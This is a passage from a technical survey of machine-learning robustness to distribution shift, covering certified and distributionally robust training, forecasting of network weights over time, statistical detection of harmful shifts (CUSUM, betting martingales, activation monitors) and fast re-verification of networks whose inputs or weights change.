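The training program searches for the most harmful setting for each example, usually with a few gradient steps, and then trains the network on the result. This guards against harsher changes than most natural ones. In the two-class example, an attacker who can shift each input separately by any amount from 0 to 1 will push class A towards the threshold and leave class B alone, which causes 15.9% errors even at the best threshold. Fading daylight shifts both classes together and causes at most 8.0%. The search can also miss the worst setting. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that newer attacks have defeated defences built against particular older ones, and that training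 against one way of altering inputs may not help against another.

Certified training replaces the maximum with an upper bound that a verifier can prove, so a low training loss on an example implies a proof for that example. However, bounds that are quick to compute are loose. Suppose two hidden neurons both equal an input $x$ between 1 and 2, and the output is their difference. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent and returns the range from −1 to 1. Training then shrinks the weights to narrow this range, which lowers accuracy. Carnegie Mellon University's *Enhancing and Verifying the Robustness of Learning-based Systems*, which describes later work by Wei, Liu and their colleagues, calls this over-regularisation and says that it lowers certified robustness too. They add a loss that makes neurons vary less and behave more stably. This method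 addresses perturbations of an input, so it contributes more to invariance than to handling streams.

Generic augmentation has a poor record on changes over time. Mixup, for example, blends pairs of training examples and their labels, but blending two portraits from the 1950s doesn't produce one from the 1980s. In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025), Mixup averaged 71.9% accuracy on seven tasks with later or otherwise shifted test data, against 72.7% for ERM.

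### Training for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

The distance $D$ determines which changes training can cover. Under Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, $Q$ can only reweight inputs that $P$ already contains, because the divergence is infinite for anything else. The car's training program could give more weight to its few dusk photographs but could not include tunnels if the data had none. Wasserstein distance, the average distance that inputs must move to turn $P$ into $Q$, allows new inputs.

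GroupDRO, a simpler version, divides the training data into known groups, such as years, and minimises the loss on the group with the highest loss. Suppose 90% of the two-class data come from daylight, with no shift, and 10% from dusk, with a shift of 1. ERM puts the threshold at 0.1, which gives 2.5% errors by day and 21.0% at dusk. GroupDRO puts it at 0.5, which gives 8.0% in both. This raises the average error over the original mix from 4.3% to 8.0%, which is reasonable only if dusk is about to become common.

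GroupDRO hasn't shown a reliable advantage on real changes over time. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) compared it with ERM and several other methods on Wild-Time's portraits, satellite images, headlines and scientific papers, and found that no method was consistently best.

Kumar and colleagues offer a proof instead of a training objective. Their method applies a random transformation to each input in use, then passes the result to any network. If the random setting has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, expected accuracy over all distributions within Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ falls by at most

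$$\psi(\epsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

The randomised versions of two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so the network's average output can't differ much between them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the guaranteed accuracy under changes of colour, hue or brightness was often higher than the measured accuracy of an undefended network.

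If a stream keeps drifting away from the original inputs, the guaranteed accuracy eventually falls to zero. If accuracy starts at 90% and the inputs drift by $0.1\sigma$ per step, the formula guarantees about 70% after five steps, 52% after ten and 22% after twenty. A larger $\sigma$ makes the guarantee last longer but distorts every input more. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy over a population, so it does not ensure that the network correctly classifies the pedestrian in the current frame.

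The proof requires transformations to add up. For example, brightening a picture by one amount and then by another must equal brightening it by the sum, and opposite amounts must cancel. Over-exposure breaks this rule because darkening the picture can't restore the original value of a pixel that has reached pure white, so the certificate doesn't cover the tunnel's washed-out traffic light.

### Forecasting how the network should change

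Temporal domain generalisation uses the order of the training data, which the methods above mostly ignore. Its methods split the data into periods, find weights or features that suit each one, and fit a model of how these change from one period to the next. They then use that model to predict a network for a future period, without training on any data from it.

Temporal Experts Averaging, or TEA, is the method that Liu and colleagues propose. It works as follows.

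1. Train a base network on all past periods together.
2. Fine-tune it on each period in turn, starting with the newest, with a penalty on changes to important weights. This produces one "expert" $\theta_i$ per period. The experts must stay close together in weight space, because averaging the weights of very different networks usually gives a bad network.
3. Subtract the base weights from each expert and use principal component analysis to reduce the differences to a few coordinates.
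4. Forecast each coordinate for the future date with ARIMA, a standard time-series model.
5. Average the experts' weights, giving more influence to those near the forecast. If $d_i$ is the distance of expert $i$ from the forecast point and $r$ controls how sharply influence falls with distance, then

$$\theta_{\text{TEA}}=\sum_i\alpha_i\theta_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{(d_{\max}-d_i)^r}{\sum_j(d_{\max}-d_j)^r}.$$

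With three experts at distances 1, 2 and 3 and $r=1$, their shares are two-thirds, one-third and zero. TEA thus forecasts how the weights will change but only mixes existing networks. This makes it safer than true extrapolation but limits how far it can follow a trend.

TEA's average accuracy on the seven tasks was 75.8%, against 72.7% for ERM. The improvement of "up to 69%" claimed in the abstract is a relative gain over LSSAE, an earlier forecasting method that did much worse than ERM on the task in question. Weighting the experts equally gave 74.6%, and the newest expert alone gave 74.1%, so the forecast accounts for little more than one point of the gain. The forecast does carry some information, since reversing the order of the coefficients cut accuracy to 70.1%. When the data arrived one period at a time and ordinary training could continue from the previous network, TEA's lead shrank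 to a little over one point.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, extrapolate more directly. Their method, LoTiC, builds on LoRA, which leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_{\text{pre}}$ fixed and adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Training a separate $B$ and $A$ for every period makes forecasting difficult, because many different pairs have the same product, so the numbers can jump about even when the network's behaviour barely changes. LoTiC shares $B$ and $A$ across all periods and lets only a small square matrix between them vary:

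$$W(t)=W_{\text{pre}}+B\,F_t\,A,\qquad F_t=\exp(tG).$$

Training fits $B$, $A$ and the matrix $G$ to the past periods. Putting a later $t$ into the formula then predicts a future network. For LLaMA-3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the method adds 6,144 trainable numbers to LoRA's 4.7 million.

| Task | Pretrained model | Error, ERM with LoRA | Error, LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating two-moons | DistilBERT, 66 million | 18.5% | 0.6% |
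| Yearbook portraits | DINOv2-L, 0.3 billion | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Topic of news headlines | DistilBERT, 66 million | 29.2% | 28.4% |
| Topic of news headlines | LLaMA-3, 8 billion | 19.3% | 19.0% |
| Field of scientific papers | DistilBERT, 66 million | 54.1% | 51.8% |
| Field of scientific papers | LLaMA-3, 8 billion | 43.5% | 42.6% |

The two-moons result is striking, but the task is artificial. Two crescents of points rotate by exactly 18° per period, and matrix exponentials describe constant rotation naturally, so the task suits the method. The portraits contain real change, and the benefit there is large, but it depends on the assumed form of motion. With the smaller DINOv2-B, error was 9.3% for the exponential, 11.5% when a small network computed $F_t$ from the date, and 12.9% for a recurrent model, against 13.8% for ERM. On text the gains are small. For scientific papers with LLaMA-3,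 simply fine-tuning on one period after another gave 41.8% error, slightly lower than LoTiC.

Cai and colleagues also tested a version of TEA adapted to LoRA. It did slightly worse than ERM on the portraits, where Liu and colleagues had reported TEA's biggest improvement. This suggests that TEA's advantage depends on the set-up. It isn't a failed replication, because the two studies used different networks and divided the data into periods differently.

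*Learning Robust Spectral Dynamics for Temporal Domain Generalization* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses seasons and other cycles, which neither TEA nor LoTiC was chiefly designed for. It uses a Fourier transform to split the history of the weights into strong, mostly slow patterns and fast fluctuations, then extrapolates the patterns and smooths the fluctuations. *FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to data that arrive at irregular times, and gives bounds on how errors in the estimated patterns propagate as the forecast reaches further ahead. For example, a forecast based on a year of 370 days instead of 365 will be about seven weeks late after a decade.

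### Forecasts against the newest network

A forecast helps only if the trend continues. Suppose the shift in the two-class example grew from 0 to 1 over ten periods, and engineers learned the right threshold in each. They now need a threshold for ten periods from now. They can keep the latest threshold, which is 1, or extend the trend to 2.

| What happens | Error with newest threshold | Error with extrapolated threshold |
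|---|---|---|
| Shift continues to 2 | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Shift stops at 1 | 2.3% | 25.0% |
| Shift returns to 0 | 25.0% | 48.9% |

Madaan and colleagues compared these strategies on real data. They fine-tuned networks on one period after another and then tried to improve on the newest by averaging it with older ones, by shrinking all its weights slightly, or by extrapolating in a straight line:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}.$$

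They chose $\alpha$ using only past data, as an engineer would have to. No method consistently beat the newest network. Shrinking the weights helped T5, a language model from Google, on news text but not on the Wild-Time tasks. Even when they chose $\alpha$ using future data, only as a diagnosis, the best value was often below one and sometimes negative, which means the weights should have moved backwards. Their comparison makes the newest network the baseline to beat, but it doesn't refute LoTiC, which forecasts in a learned subspace.

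### Changes that nobody foresaw

All these methods need a description of the change before it happens, whether as a transformation, a set of groups, a distance or a trend. It is fair to object that they cover only foreseen changes and that a trend is useless at an abrupt break. Liu and colleagues accept the second objection and state that TEA has no guarantee under abrupt change. When they shuffled the order of the training periods to simulate such a change, TEA's accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.5% to 60.9%, still above ERM's 59.8%. But shuffling only removes the trend from the training data and leaves the test images unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when new images suddenly stop resembling past ones.

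The best reply is that large-scale pretraining makes much of this foresight unnecessary. Pretraining minimises a general loss, such as the error in predicting the next word, over a huge, varied dataset before anyone trains the network for its task. It changes $P$ instead of adding a worst case to the objective. Its main drawback is the computation it requires, since it usually raises ordinary accuracy as well. Cai and colleagues found that replacing DistilBERT with LLaMA-3 cut ERM's error on later headlines by 9.9 points, and LoTiC then cut it by another 0.3.

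This comparison favours pretraining more than it should. Meta released LLaMA-3 in 2024, and the headlines date from the 2010s, so the model may already have seen text about the events in the later headlines used as test data. A news classifier in use today cannot have seen text about future events. A larger pretrained model also does not always do better. Qwen3 has nine times as many parameters as DistilBERT but had a slightly higher error on the headlines under ERM.

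Broad pretraining does not keep a fine-tuned network current either. Madaan and colleagues tested T5 on news articles published years before Google collected the model's pretraining text in 2019. Yet when they fine-tuned a network only once, on news from January 2012, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was about 30% higher than that of a network they updated every month.

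The reply is largely right about average accuracy under familiar conditions such as fog, dusk and snow, and broad pretraining is probably better to try first than forecasting weights. But pretraining doesn't prove that the network will handle a particular input correctly, and it can't cover conditions that arose after the data were collected. When American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, for example, a trend fitted to weights from the ICD-9 years would not have reflected the new codes. But the government had announced the switch years ahead, so an engineer who knew of it could have translated old records into the new codes and trained on both.

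## Can a harmful change be detected before the correct answers are known?

Unlike the switch to ICD-10, most changes happen without warning. A deployed system needs an alarm to detect them, because the alarm determines when to stop the system, update its weights or call for a repair.

A rising error rate can signal a harmful change, but measuring errors requires labels, which may come too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a classifier for mental-health data and a monitor that tracks its precision, the share of positive predictions that are right. When labels arrived immediately, the monitor raised an alarm soon after performance began to fall. When labels were delayed by months to years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

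Inputs are available immediately, but many changes in them do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on images altered by motion blur, by a zigzag line across the image, or by moving the digit within the frame. Only moving the digit consistently raised the error rate beyond their tolerance, although it looks the least serious of the three to a person.

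Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the same shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the inputs. Retraining makes sense for a population change, but a software fault needs to be fixed at its source.

### Comparing two samples of inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. Engineers keep a reference sample from training, collect a window of recent inputs, and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. For inputs that are single numbers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses

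$$D=\max_x\,\lvert F_{\text{ref}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)\rvert,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of a sample at or below $x$. With $n$ inputs in each sample and no change, $D$ exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ only 5% of the time. Images contain too many numbers to compare this way, so engineers usually test features from inside the network instead.

In the earlier two-class example, a shift of 1 gives a true $D$ of 0.34, which exceeds the threshold once each sample has about 32 inputs. A shift of 0.1 gives a true $D$ of 0.04, which requires about 2,300 inputs per sample. Larger windows therefore detect smaller changes but take longer to fill. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found the same trend on aerial images, though the benefit of a larger window varied a lot between models and methods.

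The test measures how much the inputs have changed, not whether the change is harmful. Suppose the two classes move apart, to −2 and +2, instead of moving in the same direction. $D$ is again 0.34, but the error falls from 2.3% to below 0.01%.

Monitoring a network's outputs can show that its predictions have changed, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) notes that such a change does not by itself establish that performance has fallen. The cyclist detector described earlier flags 9.9% of frames when one frame in ten contains a cyclist. If it flags only 1.9% after dark, cyclists may be appearing in a tenth as many frames, or they may be appearing just as often while the detector misses nine out of ten.

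Running many tests also makes a false alarm more likely. With 22 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about two-thirds. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* monitored 22 input features and got sporadic alerts before any drift began. After it began, the alerts did not track the size of the drift.

### Comparing neuron activations

An activation monitor checks each input separately, so it needs no window. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build one by running the training data through the trained network, recording which neurons in a chosen layer are on or off, and storing the patterns separately for each class. The monitor gives a warning if a new input's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than $\gamma$ neurons. Their storage method handles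 about 200 neurons at most, so in larger layers they monitor only the neurons that most influence the class score.

Other monitors store a range for each neuron. *Outside the Box* (2019) develops this version, which works for any type of neuron, not only ReLU. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes both kinds of monitor.

Range monitors and on-off monitors miss different unusual activations. Suppose two neurons always rose together in training, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A range monitor accepts (1, 0) because each value is within its range, although no training input produced that combination. An on-off monitor with its threshold at 0.5 and $\gamma=0$ rejects (1, 0). However, it accepts (5, 5), which the range monitor rejects.

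Neither kind of monitor shows that an answer is wrong. If an over-exposed green light activates the same neurons as a red one, neither monitor gives a warning. Even a 1% error rate means 18 false warnings a minute for a camera at 30 frames per second. A car can't brake for each of them, so the system still has to combine evidence over time.

### Delay and false alarms

Repeating an ordinary test after every input to detect a harmful change raises the risk of a false alarm. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed a standard confidence bound with a nominal 10% error rate each time new data arrived, the chance of at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Sequential tests allow continuous checking without this problem.

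CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running score. For each input it adds the logarithm of a ratio, the input's probability after the suspected change divided by its probability before. Whenever the score would become negative, it restarts from zero. If the inputs are normal with standard deviation 1 and the suspected change raises their mean from 0 to $\delta$, the score is

$$S_t=\max\!\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+\delta x_t-\tfrac{\delta^2}{2}\big).$$

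Before the change, the added term averages $-\delta^2/2$ and the score stays near zero. Afterwards it averages $+\delta^2/2$ and the score climbs. Setting the alarm at $\ln A$ keeps the average number of inputs between false alarms at $A$ or more, so the delay is roughly

$$\frac{\ln A}{\delta^2/2}.$$

| Average inputs between false alarms, $A$ | Delay, shift of 1 standard deviation | Delay, shift of 0.1 |
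|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (5.6 minutes of video) | 18 inputs | 1,840 inputs |
| 2.6 million (one day of video) | 30 inputs | 2,950 inputs |

Reducing false alarms from one every few minutes to one a day lengthens the detection delay by only 60%, but a shift a tenth the size takes a hundred times as long to detect. At 30 frames per second, a delay of 18 frames is 0.6 seconds and a delay of 1,840 frames is about a minute. Real delays would be longer because the formula assumes independent inputs, whereas consecutive video frames are nearly identical.

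Gradual change is small at first, so the early inputs carry almost no evidence of it. If the mean rises by $r$ standard deviations per input, the expected evidence after $n$ inputs is only about $r^2n^3/6$, even for a detector set to exactly this slope. With $r=0.001$ and $A=10{,}000$, it reaches the threshold after about 380 inputs, when the mean has moved 0.38 standard deviations. Slower drift takes longer to detect, but the mean has moved less by the time of the alarm. At a tenth of this rate, detection takes about 1,770 inputs, and the mean has moved 0.18 standard deviations.

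That result depends on a fixed reference. A detector that compares each window with the one before it can miss slow drift. With windows of 100 inputs and $r=0.001$, neighbouring windows differ by 0.1 standard deviations, less than the 0.14 standard error of the difference between their means. The result also depends on $\delta$, the shift the CUSUM is set to detect. With $\delta=1$ and a true shift of 0.1, each input adds an average of −0.4 to the score, so it keeps falling back to zero.

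### Betting martingales

A betting martingale doesn't require a model of the inputs after the change. Suppose the requirement is an error rate of at most 5%, and labels are available. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and bets that errors are more frequent than that. With $E_t=1$ for an error and 0 for a correct answer,

$$K_t=K_{t-1}\big[1+\lambda_t(E_t-0.05)\big],$$

where the monitor sets the stake $\lambda_t\ge 0$ before it receives $E_t$. At $\lambda_t=4$, each error multiplies the capital by 4.8 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate is 5%, these factors average exactly 1, so the capital has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$. A monitor that raises its alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs. CUSUM's guarantee is weaker,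 since it controls only the average time between false alarms.

In the two-class example, a shift of 1 raises the error to 25%, and the alarm comes after about 20 labels. A shift of 0.5 raises the error to 8%, and the alarm takes about 570 labels even with the best constant stake.

Conformal test martingales use the same principle to bet that the data no longer come from one fixed distribution. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that these raise an alarm at any such deviation, harmful or not. Their own test looks for harm directly. They compute an upper bound $U$ on the original error rate from labelled examples, and a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error since deployment that holds at all times simultaneously. The alarm condition is

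$$L_t>U+\epsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase the operator will tolerate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen $\delta$, even if the inputs keep drifting, provided the observations are independent and the loss is bounded.

But the average error rate since deployment can be slow to reveal a sudden failure. If the error rate jumps from 2.3% to 25% after 10,000 inputs, the average takes another 2,800 inputs to rise by five percentage points. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every input and raise an alarm when any of the tests does.

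### Few labels, or none

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small supply of labels. A second model labels the remaining inputs, and the few true labels correct its bias. With $n$ labelled inputs $x_i$, $N$ unlabelled inputs $\tilde x_j$, and a tilde on labels from the second model, the simplest version of their estimate at each step is

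$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\ell(f(x_i),\tilde y_i)\big].$$

The estimate is correct on average however bad the second model is, though a better one makes it less noisy.

One test used an image classifier under slowly increasing noise, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step and at most a 25% chance of a false alarm. The true risk crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor using both kinds of images raised an alarm at about step 760 and a monitor using only the labelled images at about 800, while a label-free monitor never did. On a language model answering questions, the risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the first two monitors raised alarms at about 500 and 530. The improvement is modest, and the better monitor still needed about 160 true labels after the crossing to detect the image classifier's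 failure. The method also needs fresh labels from current conditions, which aren't available in payment fraud detection, for example.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no labels after deployment. It trains a second model to predict the first model's errors, then monitors how often the predicted error exceeds a threshold chosen on labelled data. The second model only has to rank inputs roughly by risk. In the main test, classifiers trained on the 2014 census data of one American state predicted incomes in other states and years. Only about 2% of the monitor's alarms were false, but it detected just 48% of the harmful shifts. Detection came an average of 427 inputs after the shift began.

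A network that adapts in use is harder to monitor, because its confidence changes along with its weights. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use the network's uncertainty as a stand-in for its error, and recalculate the uncertainty threshold after each update by running the new weights on 1,000 labelled examples from the original distribution. They allowed at most a 20% chance of a false alarm. Under the most severe noise in ImageNet-C, the alarm came within 25 batches for each adaptation method they tested. It did not go off on clean images, or on satellite images where error rose but stayed within tolerance. When they deliberately set the learning rate too high, the network began assigning every image to the same class, and the monitor detected this shortly afterwards. Such an alarm could trigger a reset to the network's original weights.

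These results are encouraging, but Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor never raised an alarm in Zhang and colleagues' image experiment. Its guarantee depends on how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, and checking this in use requires labels. Schirmer and colleagues also acknowledge that the delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

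### The limit on judging accuracy without labels

No method can avoid this need for assumptions. The same stream of unlabelled inputs could occur whether the network's answers are all correct or all wrong, and a detector that sees only those inputs would behave identically in both cases. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove the general result that, unless one restricts which classifiers are possible, the new accuracy is identifiable only if the assumptions about the shift determine $P(y\mid x)$ uniquely. Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't help. As *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, they make the estimate of $P(x)$ more precise but don't determine how the labels arise.

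The ambiguity also affects ordinary shifts. Suppose a classifier answers "pedestrian" whenever it finds a certain feature. In training, half the frames contain a pedestrian, and the feature appears in 90% of those and 20% of the rest, so the error rate is 15%. In use, the share of frames with the feature falls from 55% to 34%. If the cause is label shift, only 20% of frames now contain pedestrians and the error rate has risen to 18%. If it is covariate shift, the error rate has fallen to 13.5%. The classifier could therefore have become worse or better, given the same observations.

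| Assumption | What it allows | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, with no inputs outside the training range | Reweight known errors by how common each input now is | The correct answers change, or new kinds of input appear |
| Label shift | Reweight known errors by how common each class now is | The classes look different |
| Calibration | Read accuracy from average confidence | The network is confidently wrong |
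| Stable ranking of errors | Count the inputs that look risky | Errors occur on inputs that look safe |

Assuming calibration is convenient in practice, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a widely used tool based on this assumption typically overestimates performance when the relationship between inputs and labels changes. Garg and colleagues instead choose a confidence threshold so that the share of original inputs with confidence below it equals the error rate on those inputs. They then estimate the error rate on new data as the share of new inputs below the threshold. On their benchmarks, this method was two to four times more accurate than earlier ones. In the two-class example with a shift of 1, however, it would estimate an error rate of about 8% when the true rate is 25%.

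A proven limit on false alarms does not guarantee that a monitor will detect harmful changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for monitoring pretrained models for tabular data. The method fine-tunes part of the model to contradict its original answers on a new batch while staying correct on labelled examples, and treats the batch as suspect if this is unusually easy. If the settings are fixed in advance, the false-alarm probability after $K$ calibration runs is at most $\alpha+1/(K+1)$. The paper's theorem about detecting shifts covers only extreme ones, and the theorem's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where it was estimated.

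Unlabelled inputs are enough to check whether two networks give the same answers. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) uses a betting martingale to bound how often an updated model disagrees with its predecessor outside the range of inputs the update was meant to affect. For some carefully constrained updates to language models, a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled questions were enough to certify a disagreement rate of at most 5%. An operator can therefore limit, without labels, how far an updated network departs from its predecessor, but needs labels or assumptions to tell which is right when they disagree.

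## Can a network be verified again each time its inputs or weights change?

The monitors described so far assess a network using inputs it has already processed, whereas a verifier can check a whole set of inputs in advance. But each proof applies to one set of weights and one set of inputs, and either may have changed by the time the verifier finishes.

The online check that Wei and Liu propose covers only the current network and the current input set, so it is easier than an offline check of every future set. But it has to finish at every step, and existing verifiers were too slow for that. Wei and Liu therefore reuse work from the previous step, which helps only if consecutive problems are similar. For inputs, they measure similarity by the distance $\Delta_{in}$ that the input set moves. For weights, they use the change in each layer $i$:

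$$\Delta^i_{layer}(t_1,t_2)=\lVert W_i(t_1)-W_i(t_2)\rVert_\infty .$$

### Reachable sets and branches

The verifier computes a reachable set, which is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from a given input set. Wei and Liu illustrate this with a tiny network whose input lies in $[-5,3]$ and whose output must lie in $[-2,12]$. The function

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

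reproduces all the numbers in their example. On $[-5,3]$ the first term lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 3. Interval arithmetic adds these ranges and gives $[0,13]$, which exceeds the limit of 12. However, an output of 13 would require $x$ to be −5 and 3 at once. The true range is $[0,10]$, so the network meets the requirement and the bound is merely too loose to prove it.

Splitting the input set at −1 into two pieces, called branches, solves the problem. On $[-5,-1]$ the second term is always 0, so the reachable set is $[2,10]$. On $[-1,3]$ the reachable set is $[0,5]$. Both reachable sets lie inside $[-2,12]$ and the branches cover the whole input set, so the requirement holds.

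The general algorithm keeps a queue of branches and works through it.

1. Take a branch and compute its reachable set.
2. If this set lies inside the required output set, store the branch as proved.
3. If the result is undecided, split the branch in two and add both halves to the queue.
4. If the branch contains a violation, return "Need repair" and stop.
5. If time or memory runs out first, return "Unknown".

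Splitting the input set tightens the bounds because, over a smaller set, more ReLUs have inputs that stay on one side of zero, where a ReLU is linear. Splitting also takes a lot of computation, since every round can double the number of branches. In Wei and Liu's experiments, repeatedly computing reachable sets took up to 99.4% of the running time, so they use shortcuts to try to avoid this step.

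### Shortcuts for changing inputs

Suppose the input set in the example grows from $[-5,3]$ to $[-6,3]$. The verifier can keep the old split at −1, which gives the branches $[-6,-1]$ and $[-1,3]$. These cover the whole new set, as the branches of any split do. The second branch is unchanged, so its proof is still valid. The verifier only has to recompute the reachable set of the first branch, which is now $[2,12]$ and just meets the limit. Growth to −7 would cause a real violation, since $f(-7)=14$. In general, the old result for a branch remains valid whenever the new branch lies inside the old one, and a linear program can check this. If the old splits leave too many branches undecided, the verifier discards them and splits again from the start.

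A second shortcut is to verify a wider branch than the current step requires. When the verifier reaches $[-5,-1]$, it widens the branch to $[-6,0]$ and obtains the reachable set $[0,12]$. Any later branch inside $[-6,0]$ is then known to be safe without further computation, because a subset of the inputs can't produce new outputs. Wei and Liu call this reachable set relaxation. Wider branches have looser bounds, though. Widening by 2 instead of 1 would give $[0,15]$, which doesn't prove the branch safe.

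Building a relaxed set also takes time, so Wei and Liu build the next one in the background while the current one is in force. If the inputs move by at most $\mu$ per second, a margin of $\Delta$ lasts $\Delta/\mu$ seconds from the moment the build starts. With a build time of $T$, unbroken cover needs about

$$\frac{T}{\Delta/\mu-T}$$

builds running in parallel. A margin that lasts ten seconds and takes eight to build needs four. If it takes twelve seconds to build, it expires before it is ready, and no amount of parallel computing helps.

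The third shortcut uses the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, a number such that moving an input by some distance moves the output by at most $L$ times that distance. Write the output requirement as $Cy\le d$, where $c_j$ is row $j$ of $C$, and let $\mathcal O$ be the branch's old reachable set. Wei and Liu's lemma states that a branch that was safe at time $t_0$ is still safe at time $t$ if

$$\Delta_{in}(t_0,t)\le\min_j\ \min_{y\in\mathcal O}\ \frac{d_j-c_j^{T}y}{\lVert c_j\rVert L}.$$

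The numerator is the margin between the old outputs and limit $j$, and the denominator bounds how fast that margin can shrink as the input moves. The lemma holds because every new input $x'$ lies within $\Delta_{in}$ of some old input $x$, so $f(x')$ lies within $L\Delta_{in}$ of $f(x)$. Therefore $c_j^{T}f(x')$ can exceed $c_j^{T}f(x)$ by at most $\lVert c_j\rVert L\Delta_{in}$, which the condition keeps within the margin.

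In the example, $L=2$ and the old reachable set of $[-5,-1]$ is $[2,10]$. The upper limit allows a movement of $(12-10)/2=1$ and the lower limit allows $(2+2)/2=2$, so the branch tolerates a movement of 1, which is exactly the step from −5 to −6. Engineers can compute $L$ before deployment, and finding the spare room takes almost no extra computation after the previous check. But $L$ is only valid for fixed weights, and it tends to grow with the size of the network, which reduces the tolerated movement.

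### Shortcuts for changing weights

When the weights change and the input set stays the same, the old branches still cover that set. The verifier can keep them, but it must recompute the reachable set for each branch, since changing even one weight may affect all the reachable sets.

Interval networks avoid much of this work. An interval network replaces each weight with a range and carries the ranges through the layers. Its reachable set contains the outputs of every ordinary network whose weights lie within the ranges, so one proof covers them all. Such ranges are a simple case of a safe parameter region. If the weight −2 in the example can vary from −2.1 to −1.9, the reachable sets become $[1.9,10.5]$ and $[0,5.1]$. Both are within the limits, so an update from −2 to −2.1 needs no new proof. If the range extended below −2.4, the first set would include values above 12 and the proof would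 fail.

If an update changes only the last layer, as some forms of fine-tuning do, the earlier layers still give the same outputs for the same inputs. The verifier can store the reachable set just before the last layer and apply only the new last layer to it.

### How much time the shortcuts save

Wei and Liu tested the shortcuts on the human-motion predictor mentioned earlier, which takes three past velocities (nine numbers in all) and predicts the next three. The network has four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. Each test used 250 branches and ran for 100 steps. They simulated changing inputs by raising the limit on one velocity component by 0.001 per step, and changing weights by training the network slightly at each step. Coverage is the share of randomly drawn inputs that fall in a branch the verifier has proved safe.

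| What changes | Shortcuts | Mean time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | None | 11.23 s | 99.93% |
| Inputs | Reused branches | 2.44 s | 100.0% |
| Inputs | Reused branches, Lipschitz bound | 1.44 s | 100.0% |
| Inputs | Reused branches, relaxed sets | 1.33 s | 97.06% |
| Inputs | All three | 0.95 s | 97.01% |
| All weights | None | 11.55 s | 93.70% |
| All weights | Reused branches | 3.90 s | 93.67% |
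| All weights | Reused branches, interval network | 0.43 s | 93.14% |
| Last layer | None | 11.40 s | 94.38% |
| Last layer | Reused branches | 3.94 s | 93.69% |
| Last layer | Reused branches, interval network | 0.38 s | 93.67% |
| Last layer | Reused branches, last layer only | 0.47 s | 93.69% |
| Last layer | All three | 0.12 s | 93.67% |

The combined speed-ups are about 12-fold for changing inputs, 27-fold for changing weights and 94-fold when only the last layer changes. The factors in the paper's text differ somewhat from those in its table. For example, the text reports a reduction to about a third from reusing branches under changing inputs, while the table shows a factor of 4.6.

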